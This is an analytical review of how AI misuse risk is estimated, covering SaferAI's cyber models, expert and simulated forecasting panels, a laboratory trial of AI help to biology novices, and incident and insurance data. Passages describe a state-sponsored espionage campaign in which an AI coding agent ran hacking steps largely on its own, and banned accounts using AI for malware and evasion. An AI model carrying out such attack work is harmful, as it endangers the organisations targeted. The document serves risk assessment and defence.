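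Discussion made this error worse. On the Claude Opus 4.1 panel, one simulated expert had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the summary showed that the other answers were far lower, it lowered its own to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and "should moderate downward." Human experts also move towards the group, though less sharply. The spread of the human panel's answers shrank by about a quarter between rounds. Some of that narrowing comes from people learning from one another, but a Delphi study can't separate this from people giving in to the group.

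Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on checkable questions as something any reliable estimator must have. Failing their tests would rule the method out, but passing doesn't prove that it works for questions nobody can check. I think the two kinds of question are very different. There are plenty of similar cases to learn from when predicting one AI system's test score from nineteen others, but hardly any when predicting how many people will take up extortion once AI makes it easier, which is where the panels disagreed most.

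Agreement with human experts mainly shows that a cheap simulated panel can replace an expensive human one. It can't show that the human experts were right, particularly as the language models learned from much the same literature that the experts have read. Repeating the ransomware study took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Claude Opus 4.1, so it is practical to rerun a panel whenever the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated an expert study of sea-level rise and added measurements from after 2018, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Researchers could update the worm survey in the same way, but would have to treat the answers about numbers of attackers with caution.

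### Larger panels

Other groups have surveyed more people by asking each of them for less. The main panels differ in what they compared as well as in size:

| Panel | Who answered | What they compared | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues (ransomware) | 9 experts | No useful AI, and AI at five levels of test performance | Mean of the simulated outcomes |
| Halstead and Righetti (worms) | 17 to 21 experts and superforecasters in each wave | No further AI progress, and AI that helps lone hackers write elite exploits | Medians |
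| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | Baseline risk, and risk if AI reaches stated abilities, with and without safeguards | Medians |
| Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | 272 experts, with 34 to 163 for each risk | Current practice, and "pragmatic" efforts to reduce risk | Means |

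The worm survey had at most 21 respondents, split between experts and superforecasters, so at least one of the two medians comes from ten people or fewer. The two groups nearly agreed on how many times AI would multiply the chance of a very damaging worm, although the experts' median estimate of that chance was almost three times the superforecasters'. A few people changing their minds could move either median, but the pattern fits the idea that experts find it easier to judge how much AI changes a risk than how large the risk is.

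The biological panel has more than three times as many respondents and a more precise question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, respondents estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028. They all considered the same AI abilities and safeguards, so their disagreements were less likely to come from picturing different things. A larger panel makes the median more stable, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most experts share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares another panel's forecasts with the results of a laboratory trial, which tests one input to such estimates.

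The survey by Saeri and colleagues is by far the largest. It asked for direct estimates of harm from 24 categories of risk in MIT's AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of published AI risks. In three rounds between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030, rating only risks in their own field. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

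For "weapons and cyberattacks", the average expert gave a 21% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Taken at face value, 21% over five years is about 4.6% a year, about three times the biological panel's 1.5%.

The figures aren't comparable, though, because the MIT category is so broad. It includes AI-written malware, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous weapons used by armies, so two experts who both say 20% may be thinking of different disasters. Experts can also interpret the $100 billion threshold differently. If they add up all losses over five years, AI needs to cause only $20 billion a year, and SaferAI cites estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions. If they imagine a single attack, it has to be something like GovAI's blackout of 100 million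 people for a week. An expert using the first interpretation could reasonably say 80% and one using the second 2%, even if they expect the same events.

The survey reports means, which a few high estimates can raise well above the median. If seven out of ten experts say 5% and three say 60%, the mean is 21.5% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the chance of the extreme outcomes, so the choice between a mean and a median could matter a lot. Their 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% around the mean of 21% shows how much the mean might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. The experts' own estimates varied more widely.

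The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. If the experts were counting the same few catastrophes under several risks, the chance could be as low as about 22%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask for the combined chance and that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories do overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

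The results also depend on who chose to answer. The team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey, about the same share as in SaferAI's study. Others volunteered. Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may worry about AI more than experts in general do, and that specialists usually give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do. They report that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but by that standard a forecast of about 2% would agree with an estimate of 21%.

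The survey isn't fully independent of the risk models either, because some of the same people worked on both. Many of the survey's panellists are also its co-authors, and the co-authors include Murray of SaferAI, and Jackson and Raman of the Berkeley group. If the survey and the models both rate cyberattacks and weapons as serious risks, policymakers can't treat that agreement as fully independent confirmation.

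The survey's most important limitation for this subject is that it has no scenario without AI. Its two scenarios differ in how hard governments and companies try to reduce the risk, so the drop from 21% to 12% estimates what safeguards could do, not uplift. Even that estimate is hard to interpret, because each expert had to decide what counted as pragmatic efforts. The survey is better evidence about which risks experts want governments to deal with first. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 27% chose the category of weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other.

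The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports another direct survey, from May and June 2026, with a longer time horizon. Experts and superforecasters thought that a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050.

### Using numbers to find a disagreement

SaferAI's team call the nine models in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* a first attempt and invite criticism. They don't defend their numbers as accurate, but argue mainly that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. If one expert says that AI will make ransomware "significantly" worse and another says it won't, they may not know whether they disagree about the number of gangs, the chance of success, or only the meaning of "significantly".

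Experts at the ransomware workshop disagreed about how many gangs AI would add. Some argued that skill isn't what keeps newcomers out, because they have to be accepted by an established ransomware operation. LockBit, one such operation, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download, and still others doubted that victims would take an unknown gang seriously. A critic who thinks AI wouldn't bring in any new gangs can replace the panel's 30 with the baseline's 10, which cuts the estimate for the most capable AI by two-thirds if nothing else changes.

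The best evidence for the defence comes from Lorenz and Fritz. They could trace the ransom disagreement to an ambiguous question because they had each expert's separate answers, with reasons. If each expert had given only a single figure for total damage, probably nobody would have noticed the ambiguity.

People who see a number tend to keep their own estimates close to it. Murray and colleagues worry that this happened when they showed their finished baselines to expert reviewers. They suggest having several experts build baselines separately and then reconcile them, which would be more expensive. Critics who start from SaferAI's published figures could also stay close to them, especially for quantities that nobody has measured.

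Disagreements are also easier to find than to explain. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 written explanations from the human and simulated ransomware panels by the kinds of reasoning they contained, such as appeals to a technical limit or to the attackers' point of view. After accounting for the panel and the question, the kinds of reasoning explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates. On the number of gangs, the two simulated panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a crowded market equally often, but their medians were still 6.5 times apart. They differed over how much these limits would hold gangs back. Asking each expert to put a number on the limit, for example how many people would join a ransomware gang if the technical work were easy, would probably explain more of the gap than asking for longer reasons.

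## Forecasts checked against a laboratory trial and model tests

A few expert forecasts can now be checked against outcomes, though the panels' estimates of how many people would join a ransomware gang still can't be. In the summer of 2025 a laboratory trial measured how much AI helped beginners with hands-on biology, and 77 people forecast the result before they knew it. AI systems have also passed a test that most of the experts on one panel hadn't expected them to pass until after 2030.

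### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the best AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

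Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a model virus. Nobody taught participants how to do the tasks. They were given a goal for each one, a stocked laboratory and a list of supplies that included useless ones, and they could make as many attempts as they had time for. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

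| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who stayed to the end | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The gap in the top row comes down to one person, so it's no reason to think AI made people worse. AI may also have helped a good deal, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At those limits, AI would have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6. Of the three rows, only the bottom one is statistically significant, but that result is less secure because it leaves out the people who quit, so the two groups may no longer be alike.

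The trial was imprecise because so few people completed the core tasks. The organisers had assumed that 18.8% would do so without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. At the completion rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rough doubling. Raising that chance to 90% would take more than 400 people in each group.

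Hong and colleagues also fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, which they hadn't planned before the trial. The model assumes that the tasks have something in common, so the many successes at growing cells inform its estimates for the tasks that hardly anyone finished. It also allows for differences in participants' ability. It estimates that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

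For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.3, although the raw counts go in the opposite direction. That figure deserves less weight if results on growing cells are a poor guide to results on assembling DNA.

People with AI also got further before they gave up or ran out of time. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But someone who reaches the tenth step has completed the nine before it, so a few people who got far can raise a group's completion rate on many steps.

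AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used it most did no better at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, and that four hours of training may not have been enough to learn to use the systems well. If the second explanation is right, the trial understates what a more practised user could do.

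### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each trial group would complete the core tasks. The table's last column divides the AI group's figure by the internet group's.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
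| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Organisers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |

All the groups overestimated how many people would succeed. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, overestimated by the most, expecting nearly a third of beginners to succeed with only the internet. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

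That ranking is uncertain because the groups were small and the differences between them weren't statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly resampled its forecasters at random, the order held in more than three-quarters of the samples. Success rates also turned out to be low, which favours forecasters who habitually give low estimates, and one trial isn't enough to distinguish that habit from insight.

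The trial shows that the forecasters overestimated how many beginners could complete the core tasks. If AI users really had a 27% chance of completing them, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen less than once in 100,000 trials. The trial only suggests that the forecasters also overestimated how much AI multiplies the number of successful beginners, because their ratio of 2.3 lies inside both of the trial's intervals, though near the top.

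The virologists forecast the ratio best. Their estimate of 1.3 is close to the statistical model's estimates, although this may be luck because there were only 17 virologists. In the worm survey, too, experts and superforecasters disagreed about the size of the risk but nearly agreed on how many times AI would multiply it. A modeler using expert judgement to estimate uplift might therefore ask experts for a multiplier and get the baseline from measurements.

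The experts overestimated the difficulty of some tasks and underestimated that of others. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it at the bench from someone experienced, but more than half the participants without AI managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

### From laboratory skills to outbreaks

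The institute also asked the 77 forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Looking only at the people who forecast the trial best hardly narrows that range. The 15 who did best on a set of 12 questions about the trial gave a median of 0.18%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.01% to about 0.7%. Ten of the 15 were superforecasters, who tend to give lower probabilities to disasters than specialists do, so even the small gap may have little to do with how well they forecast the trial.

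Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For the 15 most accurate forecasters, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The answers moved closer together, but the institute can't separate the effect of the trial from the effect of seeing the other forecasts.

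The forecasters lowered their risk estimate by only a third, even though the result surprised most of them. They made a much larger cut to their estimate of how many beginners could complete a full virus-making procedure. The two changes are consistent if they thought that the risk comes from accidents and people who already have training, as well as from beginners with AI.

The forecasters' answers to hypothetical questions fit this reading. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the yearly outbreak risk at 0.7% instead of 0.3%. If half the participants succeeded, the figure would be 1.3%. Across these answers, the risk rises roughly in a straight line, starting at about 0.2% if no beginner succeeds and increasing by about 0.2 percentage points for each ten-point rise in the success rate.

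Righetti's model is much steeper. A ten-point rise among science graduates, together with satisfactory attack plans, adds 0.85 percentage points a year, counting only lone attackers. The attack plans account for part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Someone who accepts Righetti's numbers should react about four times as strongly to a successful repeat of the trial as the median forecaster said they would.

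### Righetti's ten points

Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had already made his AI case conditional on a result of this kind. In his central inputs, the ten-point rise increases the share of science graduates who could make a virus like influenza from about 1% to about 11%, and his result depends mainly on this rise. When his central inputs are multiplied together, these graduates account for about half of the baseline risk and nearly three-quarters of the risk in the AI case.

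The Active Site trial found a fall of 1.4 points. A standard calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% interval for the difference from a fall of about ten points to a rise of about seven. This is evidence against a ten-point rise for these people on these tasks with mid-2025 AI. It doesn't directly show whether Righetti's condition was met, because the trial measured something else.

The trial was easier in several ways than the work Righetti describes. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the process into separate tasks, simplified the DNA assembly and used a simpler virus than influenza. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone. Righetti's baseline of 1% is therefore compatible with the trial's 6.6%, and would mean that about one in seven of the people who completed the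 core tasks could also manage everything the trial left out.

In other ways the trial was harder. Participants had about 156 hours, while a determined attacker could work for a year. They couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for advice. Most hadn't finished a degree, and 18% were studying humanities or other non-science subjects, so they were less prepared than Righetti's graduates. The trial also didn't test the other half of Righetti's condition, which concerns planning an attack.

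Despite these differences, most of the institute's forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks would be strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza. If they were right, the trial can give a rough idea of how 2025 systems affected Righetti's total. If AI multiplies the share of people able to make a virus by 1.4 in every group and changes nothing else, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 0.21%. With a multiplier of 2.62, the top of the trial's interval, it rises to about 0.4%, well below the 1.0% in his AI case.

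That calculation leaves out people's intentions. Righetti's AI case also doubles the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year, from three to six per 100 million.

The trial also covers only beginners. Righetti treats people with doctorates in laboratory biology separately and assumes that AI would raise the share of them who could make such a virus from 20% to 40%. They account for about a third of his baseline risk. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, says that trials with experts will be much harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

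### Wrong advice from the 2025 systems

A low success rate with AI could mean that beginners lack practical skill, which text can't easily teach, or that the AI gave them bad advice, which newer systems could fix much sooner. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate these explanations by reviewing the AI group's notebooks and conversations, in a project by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND.

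A later analysis looked at a step in the DNA assembly task that needs no practical skill, which was working out which of the supplied pieces of DNA would fit together. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 AI users who ordered materials had ordered the right pieces. But many of them had also ordered wrong ones, and the notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt. Another four used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

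Those 12 successes out of the 56 suggest that about four in five people failed at the bench, but the success rate among the 29 is 41%. If all 60 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway.

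They also report that AI systems from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The forecasters who had just seen the 2025 result expected very little change. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. In a group of 77, that range is a difference of about one success.

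If the reanalysis is right, these forecasts look too low, but it covers only one step in one of three core tasks. Participants must also grow the cells and produce the virus, and in 2025 very few people managed to produce the virus, with or without AI.

AI appears to have much larger effects on work done entirely on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The comparison supports the idea that AI helps most with tasks that involve no physical work. A modeler who applied an uplift figure from computer tasks to laboratory work could therefore overestimate the effect by a factor of three.

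No laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 systems appears to have been published. The METR post calls for one every six months and puts the cost of the first trial at $1.9 million, less than it cost to build one of the leading biology benchmarks. Finding people who can run the trials is harder than funding them, since the first took four people more than a year. The UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces a study of how well benchmark scores track what people can do in biology laboratories, a link that the 2025 forecasters misjudged.

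### When the capabilities arrived

By contrast, forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would reach particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biological panel made predictions about the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Most of the panel didn't expect AI to match the best of five teams of expert virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after they answered.

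The institute thinks that by then AI had probably met another of its conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most of the experts had expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

Taken literally, the panel's condition for a 1.5% risk has been met since April 2025. Yet later that year, the 77 people who forecast the trial gave an unconditional estimate of 0.3%, the same as the first panel had given when it expected no AI system to pass the test for five years. The two surveys defined the event slightly differently, and AI companies had some safeguards in place, which the first panel thought would reverse most of the increase in risk. Even so, many experts seem to have treated the test as a sign of something broader, then stopped doing so once an AI system had passed it.

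The trial suggests they were right to drop it, at least for beginners. The AI group had o3 from the first day. Although o3 matched the best team of virologists on written questions, it didn't measurably help the group complete the core tasks.

Forecasts about computer worms are harder to score. Halstead and Righetti collected the answers to their worm survey between July 2025 and January 2026, when AI was good at finding software flaws but weak at turning them into working attacks. Claude Mythos changed that within months, and Halstead and Righetti now call the survey's median dates of 2031 and 2029 conservative.

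They don't think AI has met their condition yet, because Anthropic hadn't released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. But they find it hard to rule out that a freely available system as good as Mythos would meet it. The condition is defined by the result of a study with human hackers, so a high score on a test of AI alone can't show whether it has been met.

Researchers have started to run studies of people using AI for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is one such study, published at RAND, and Aguirre also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber models. It recommends a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity online, which would show what criminals do with the tools, something studies of volunteers can't.

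The UK government's AI Security Institute measures AI's hacking ability by estimating the length of task that AI can complete alone, based on how long the task would take a person. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The institute doesn't know whether their results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

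A change in the doubling time from eight months to 4.7 raises the projected growth in task length over three years from about 23-fold to about 200-fold. A forecaster who assumed the slower rate when answering the worm survey in the autumn of 2025 could have reasoned well and still put the date years too late.

### The top of SaferAI's scale

These gains also matter for SaferAI's cyber models. The top setting in those models, which Murray and colleagues call saturation, represents AI that can reliably do every task in both Cybench and BountyBench.

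Results on other tests suggest that the best systems may be close to saturating SaferAI's two benchmarks. The AI Security Institute reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its narrow test suite, even with a cap on how much text they could process. Without the cap, success rates would be too high for it to calculate a time horizon. But the institute used its own tasks, so its results don't establish that any system has saturated SaferAI's benchmarks.

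BountyBench is the more doubtful of the two, since the best system SaferAI had on record in 2025 had solved only five of its tasks. It also may not have solved them "reliably", because it had several attempts at each task, while a criminal attacking a firm may get only one before someone notices.

Mythos was the first system to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on practice networks, but it did not succeed every time. It completed the 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten attempts and the attack on an industrial control system in three out of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in three out of ten attempts. The institute adds that these results don't show how AI would perform against a company that is defending itself.

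A reader who wants SaferAI's estimate for today's AI therefore has to interpolate between the autumn 2025 and saturation settings. The autumn 2025 setting is out of date and probably too low. The saturation setting might be about right for short technical tasks but too high for whole attacks. AI could saturate both benchmarks within a year or two of the risk model's publication, and SaferAI would then need harder tests.

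### Too much help, too little speed

The forecasters expected too much from the AI of 2025 and expected better AI to arrive later than it did. These mistakes partly cancel out in a forecast of risk for a particular year. Someone who thought in early 2025 that AI would match the best virologists in 2031, and would then multiply the risk of an epidemic by five, would have predicted little change in risk by 2026. That prediction may turn out to be about right, though both beliefs seem to have been wrong.

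The evidence that forecasts were wrong about the speed of AI progress is stronger for the virology test, which has a date, than for worms, where it rests only on the judgement of the people who ran the survey. The evidence that forecasts were wrong about how much AI helps beginners comes from one small trial, which leaves little doubt that beginners were less able than experts had supposed but can't rule out that AI doubled their chances of success.

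The two mistakes also affect the models differently. Faster progress means Righetti's estimate and the worm estimate apply sooner, but doesn't change their size. SaferAI's model is more vulnerable to the mistake about help, because it relies on experts to translate test scores correctly into successful attacks. If experts overestimate how much a model with a high Cybench score helps a criminal, as they seem to have overestimated how much a model with a high virology score helped a beginner, every estimate above the baseline is too high.

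There is reason to expect a smaller gap for cyberattacks. In the laboratory, a person had to carry out the AI's advice, whereas an AI with access to a computer can carry out many of the steps of a hack itself. The practice networks test this directly, and the computer-based biology tasks also suggest it. It is still uncertain whether technical success would turn into money, since a gang also has to choose victims, negotiate with them and launder the payments.

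The speed of progress also limits how useful trials are for the risk models. Developers released four new frontier systems while the Active Site trial was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. The METR post argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because building them takes months, and then use regular trials to decide how strictly to apply them. A company can tighten safeguards after a bad trial result only on systems that it runs on its own computers, not on those it has released for anyone to download.

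## Estimates set against incidents and losses

Trials with volunteers show what AI helps people do, but measuring how much damage criminals do with it requires records of real attacks. SaferAI published its nine cyber models without testing them against such records, and Murray and colleagues ask readers not to treat the results as a forecast of risk in the coming years.

The abstract of Murray and colleagues' methodology paper describes the method as "validated through extensive application" to AI-assisted hacking, but that application consisted of building the nine models, and the main check compared simulated experts with human ones. This shows that people can carry out the method, but not that its totals resemble real losses. Later in the paper, Murray and colleagues write that data on harm directly linked to AI are too scarce to make validation easy. They make an exception for biological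 weapons, where the lack of recent attacks limits how high the risk could be, though each further year without an attack lowers that limit very little.

### A tenfold rise that could go unnoticed

The methodology paper proposes testing whether a predicted tenfold rise in damage shows up in the yearly figures for real harm. SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against small firms is the natural one to test, because human experts estimated it and the baseline calculation is public.

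In the baseline, 128 attacks succeed each year and do about $104 million of damage. For the most capable AI they considered, the experts' median answers implied six times as many attempted attacks. If AI also raised the success rate from 6.4% to 10.7%, 1,280 attacks would succeed each year, ten times the baseline.

This would barely show in the yearly figures. Murray and colleagues cite a count of about 2,500 ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, or roughly 10,000 a year. Another 1,150 would raise that by about 12%. The extra damage would be about $940 million, while the yearly cost of all cybercrime could reach $1.2–1.5 trillion, according to the title of an article they cite.

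The rise would disappear because the scenario is narrow. Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the gangs and individuals who attack with ransomware rented from its developers. They estimate that about 200 are gangs of around ten people, that 80 of the 200 attack firms of the right size, and that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt their victims' data. About 10 of the 32 get in by exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software. Each cut is reasonable, but the 128 successful attacks that remain are little more than 1% of the world total.

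If AI increased every ransomware gang's attacks tenfold, the yearly total would rise from 10,000 to 100,000, and the increase would be obvious. Yearly figures can therefore be used to test the claim that AI has made ransomware in general ten times worse. Testing SaferAI's scenario would require records sorted by the victim's size, how the attackers got in and what they did to the data.

### What banned accounts used AI for

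AI developers have records of a different kind, since they can see what people ask their systems to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue from which SaferAI takes its attack steps, so it is possible to compare what criminals used AI for with what the ransomware model covers:

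| Activity | Accounts that used AI for it | How SaferAI's ransomware model treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding from defenders | 84.4% | Leaves it out as a separate step |
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% | Assumes success |
| Gaining higher privileges, and doing the final damage | 22.5% | Estimates both steps (70% and 80% without AI) |
| Moving from one machine to another | 6.5% | Estimates the step (65% without AI) |

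Criminals used AI most for the two activities that the model doesn't estimate separately. Murray and colleagues reason that a gang without tools doesn't attack at all, and that better tools or better hiding should raise the chance of success at later steps. This works only if an expert estimating the chance of running malicious code on a victim's machine remembers that AI may have helped to disguise the code.

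The table doesn't show how much AI helped, though. One gang may ask for malware it could have written itself, while another gets rare but decisive help moving through a network. Guru and colleagues therefore also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the attacker's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers asked for less help with phishing and developing tools, and more with finding user accounts inside a network and extracting data automatically.

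Guru and colleagues think the rising share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher suggests that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study also includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so its figures are shares of a selected group. Suppose Anthropic's first batch had 100 accounts, 33 of them medium-risk or higher. If the next batch also had 33 such accounts but only 26 low-risk ones, the share would rise to 56% with no increase in the number of dangerous attackers.

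The scores can't go into a risk model either. SaferAI multiplies its factors, so its model estimates no damage from an attacker with no victims. Guru and colleagues add theirs so that someone who has built working malware scores highly before anyone finds a victim. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but they say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as a sign that AI now does technical work for unskilled people. That may be right, but the study has no comparison group of attackers without AI, and people who ask AI for help with a technique don't always succeed at it, as the beginners in the Active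 Site laboratory trial found.

### An espionage campaign the model didn't expect

One event bears on SaferAI's finding that the estimated risk from espionage by a leading state's hackers was lower with the best AI of October 2025. The estimates for all four factors in that scenario fell, including the number of attacks, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to slow skilled hackers down or mislead them.

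In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which, by its account, AI did 80–90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Guru and colleagues, the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to freely available hacking tools and let it run commands and decide what to do next. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, but it stood out because the AI linked the steps together with little human help.

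A state-backed group evidently found AI useful enough to run a campaign with it, which counts against the simulated experts' explanation. The campaign doesn't show that the estimate for the whole scenario was wrong, because one campaign can't establish whether state espionage increased, and the group may belong to a lower class of attacker than the one SaferAI modeled. The group also relied on ordinary tools, while SaferAI's scenario features malware that rewrites itself. Nobody has published a figure for the damage.

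The campaign also exposes a gap in the structure, because ATT&CK has no entry for an AI that directs a whole attack. A model built from ATT&CK's steps has to count that effect somewhere else, most naturally in the number of attacks each group can make. But this number was not the largest source of change in any of SaferAI's nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit the number of attacks.

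In the ransomware baseline, Murray and colleagues estimate that an attack takes about five person-days and that six members of a ten-person gang carry out attacks. After halving the result to allow for poor coordination, they get a capacity of about 150 attacks a year. If AI did 80% of the work of an attack, the same calculation would give about 750. Other limits, such as the time it takes to negotiate ransoms, might apply well before the gang reached that number. But 750 is nearly twice the 400 that the human experts estimated for the most capable AI, so one well-documented incident could help to revise that input.

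### What one insurer paid for

Insurance claims provide evidence of the losses that attacks cause. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) analyses claims from January 2024 to June 2026 by companies with average yearly revenue of $2.04 billion. In the first half of 2026, Resilience recorded no losses from what it calls AI-specific attacks, such as tricking a company's AI system with hidden instructions or misusing AI agents. It also found no claim that involved a fully automated attack or a software flaw discovered by a frontier model.

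Over the same two and a half years, the share of losses that began with someone deceiving a person, such as by phishing or a fraudulent request to transfer money, rose from 17.7% to 85.3%. Resilience thinks AI has made such deception more convincing. The rise seems to support SaferAI's estimate that, of its nine scenarios, invoice fraud by amateurs gained most from the AI of autumn 2025.

The support weakens once the shares are turned into dollars. Resilience publishes the number of claims per 100 policies, the share of claims that led to a loss and the average size of those losses. Multiplying the three gives the losses per 100 policies, and applying the share for deception gives the part that began with it:

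| Half-year | Losses per 100 policies | Share from deception | Losses from deception per 100 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | $2.64 million | 17.7% | $0.47 million |
| July–December 2024 | $2.52 million | 41.3% | $1.04 million |
| January–June 2025 | $1.93 million | 46.9% | $0.90 million |
| July–December 2025 | $1.22 million | 75.2% | $0.92 million |
| January–June 2026 | $0.73 million | 85.3% | $0.63 million |

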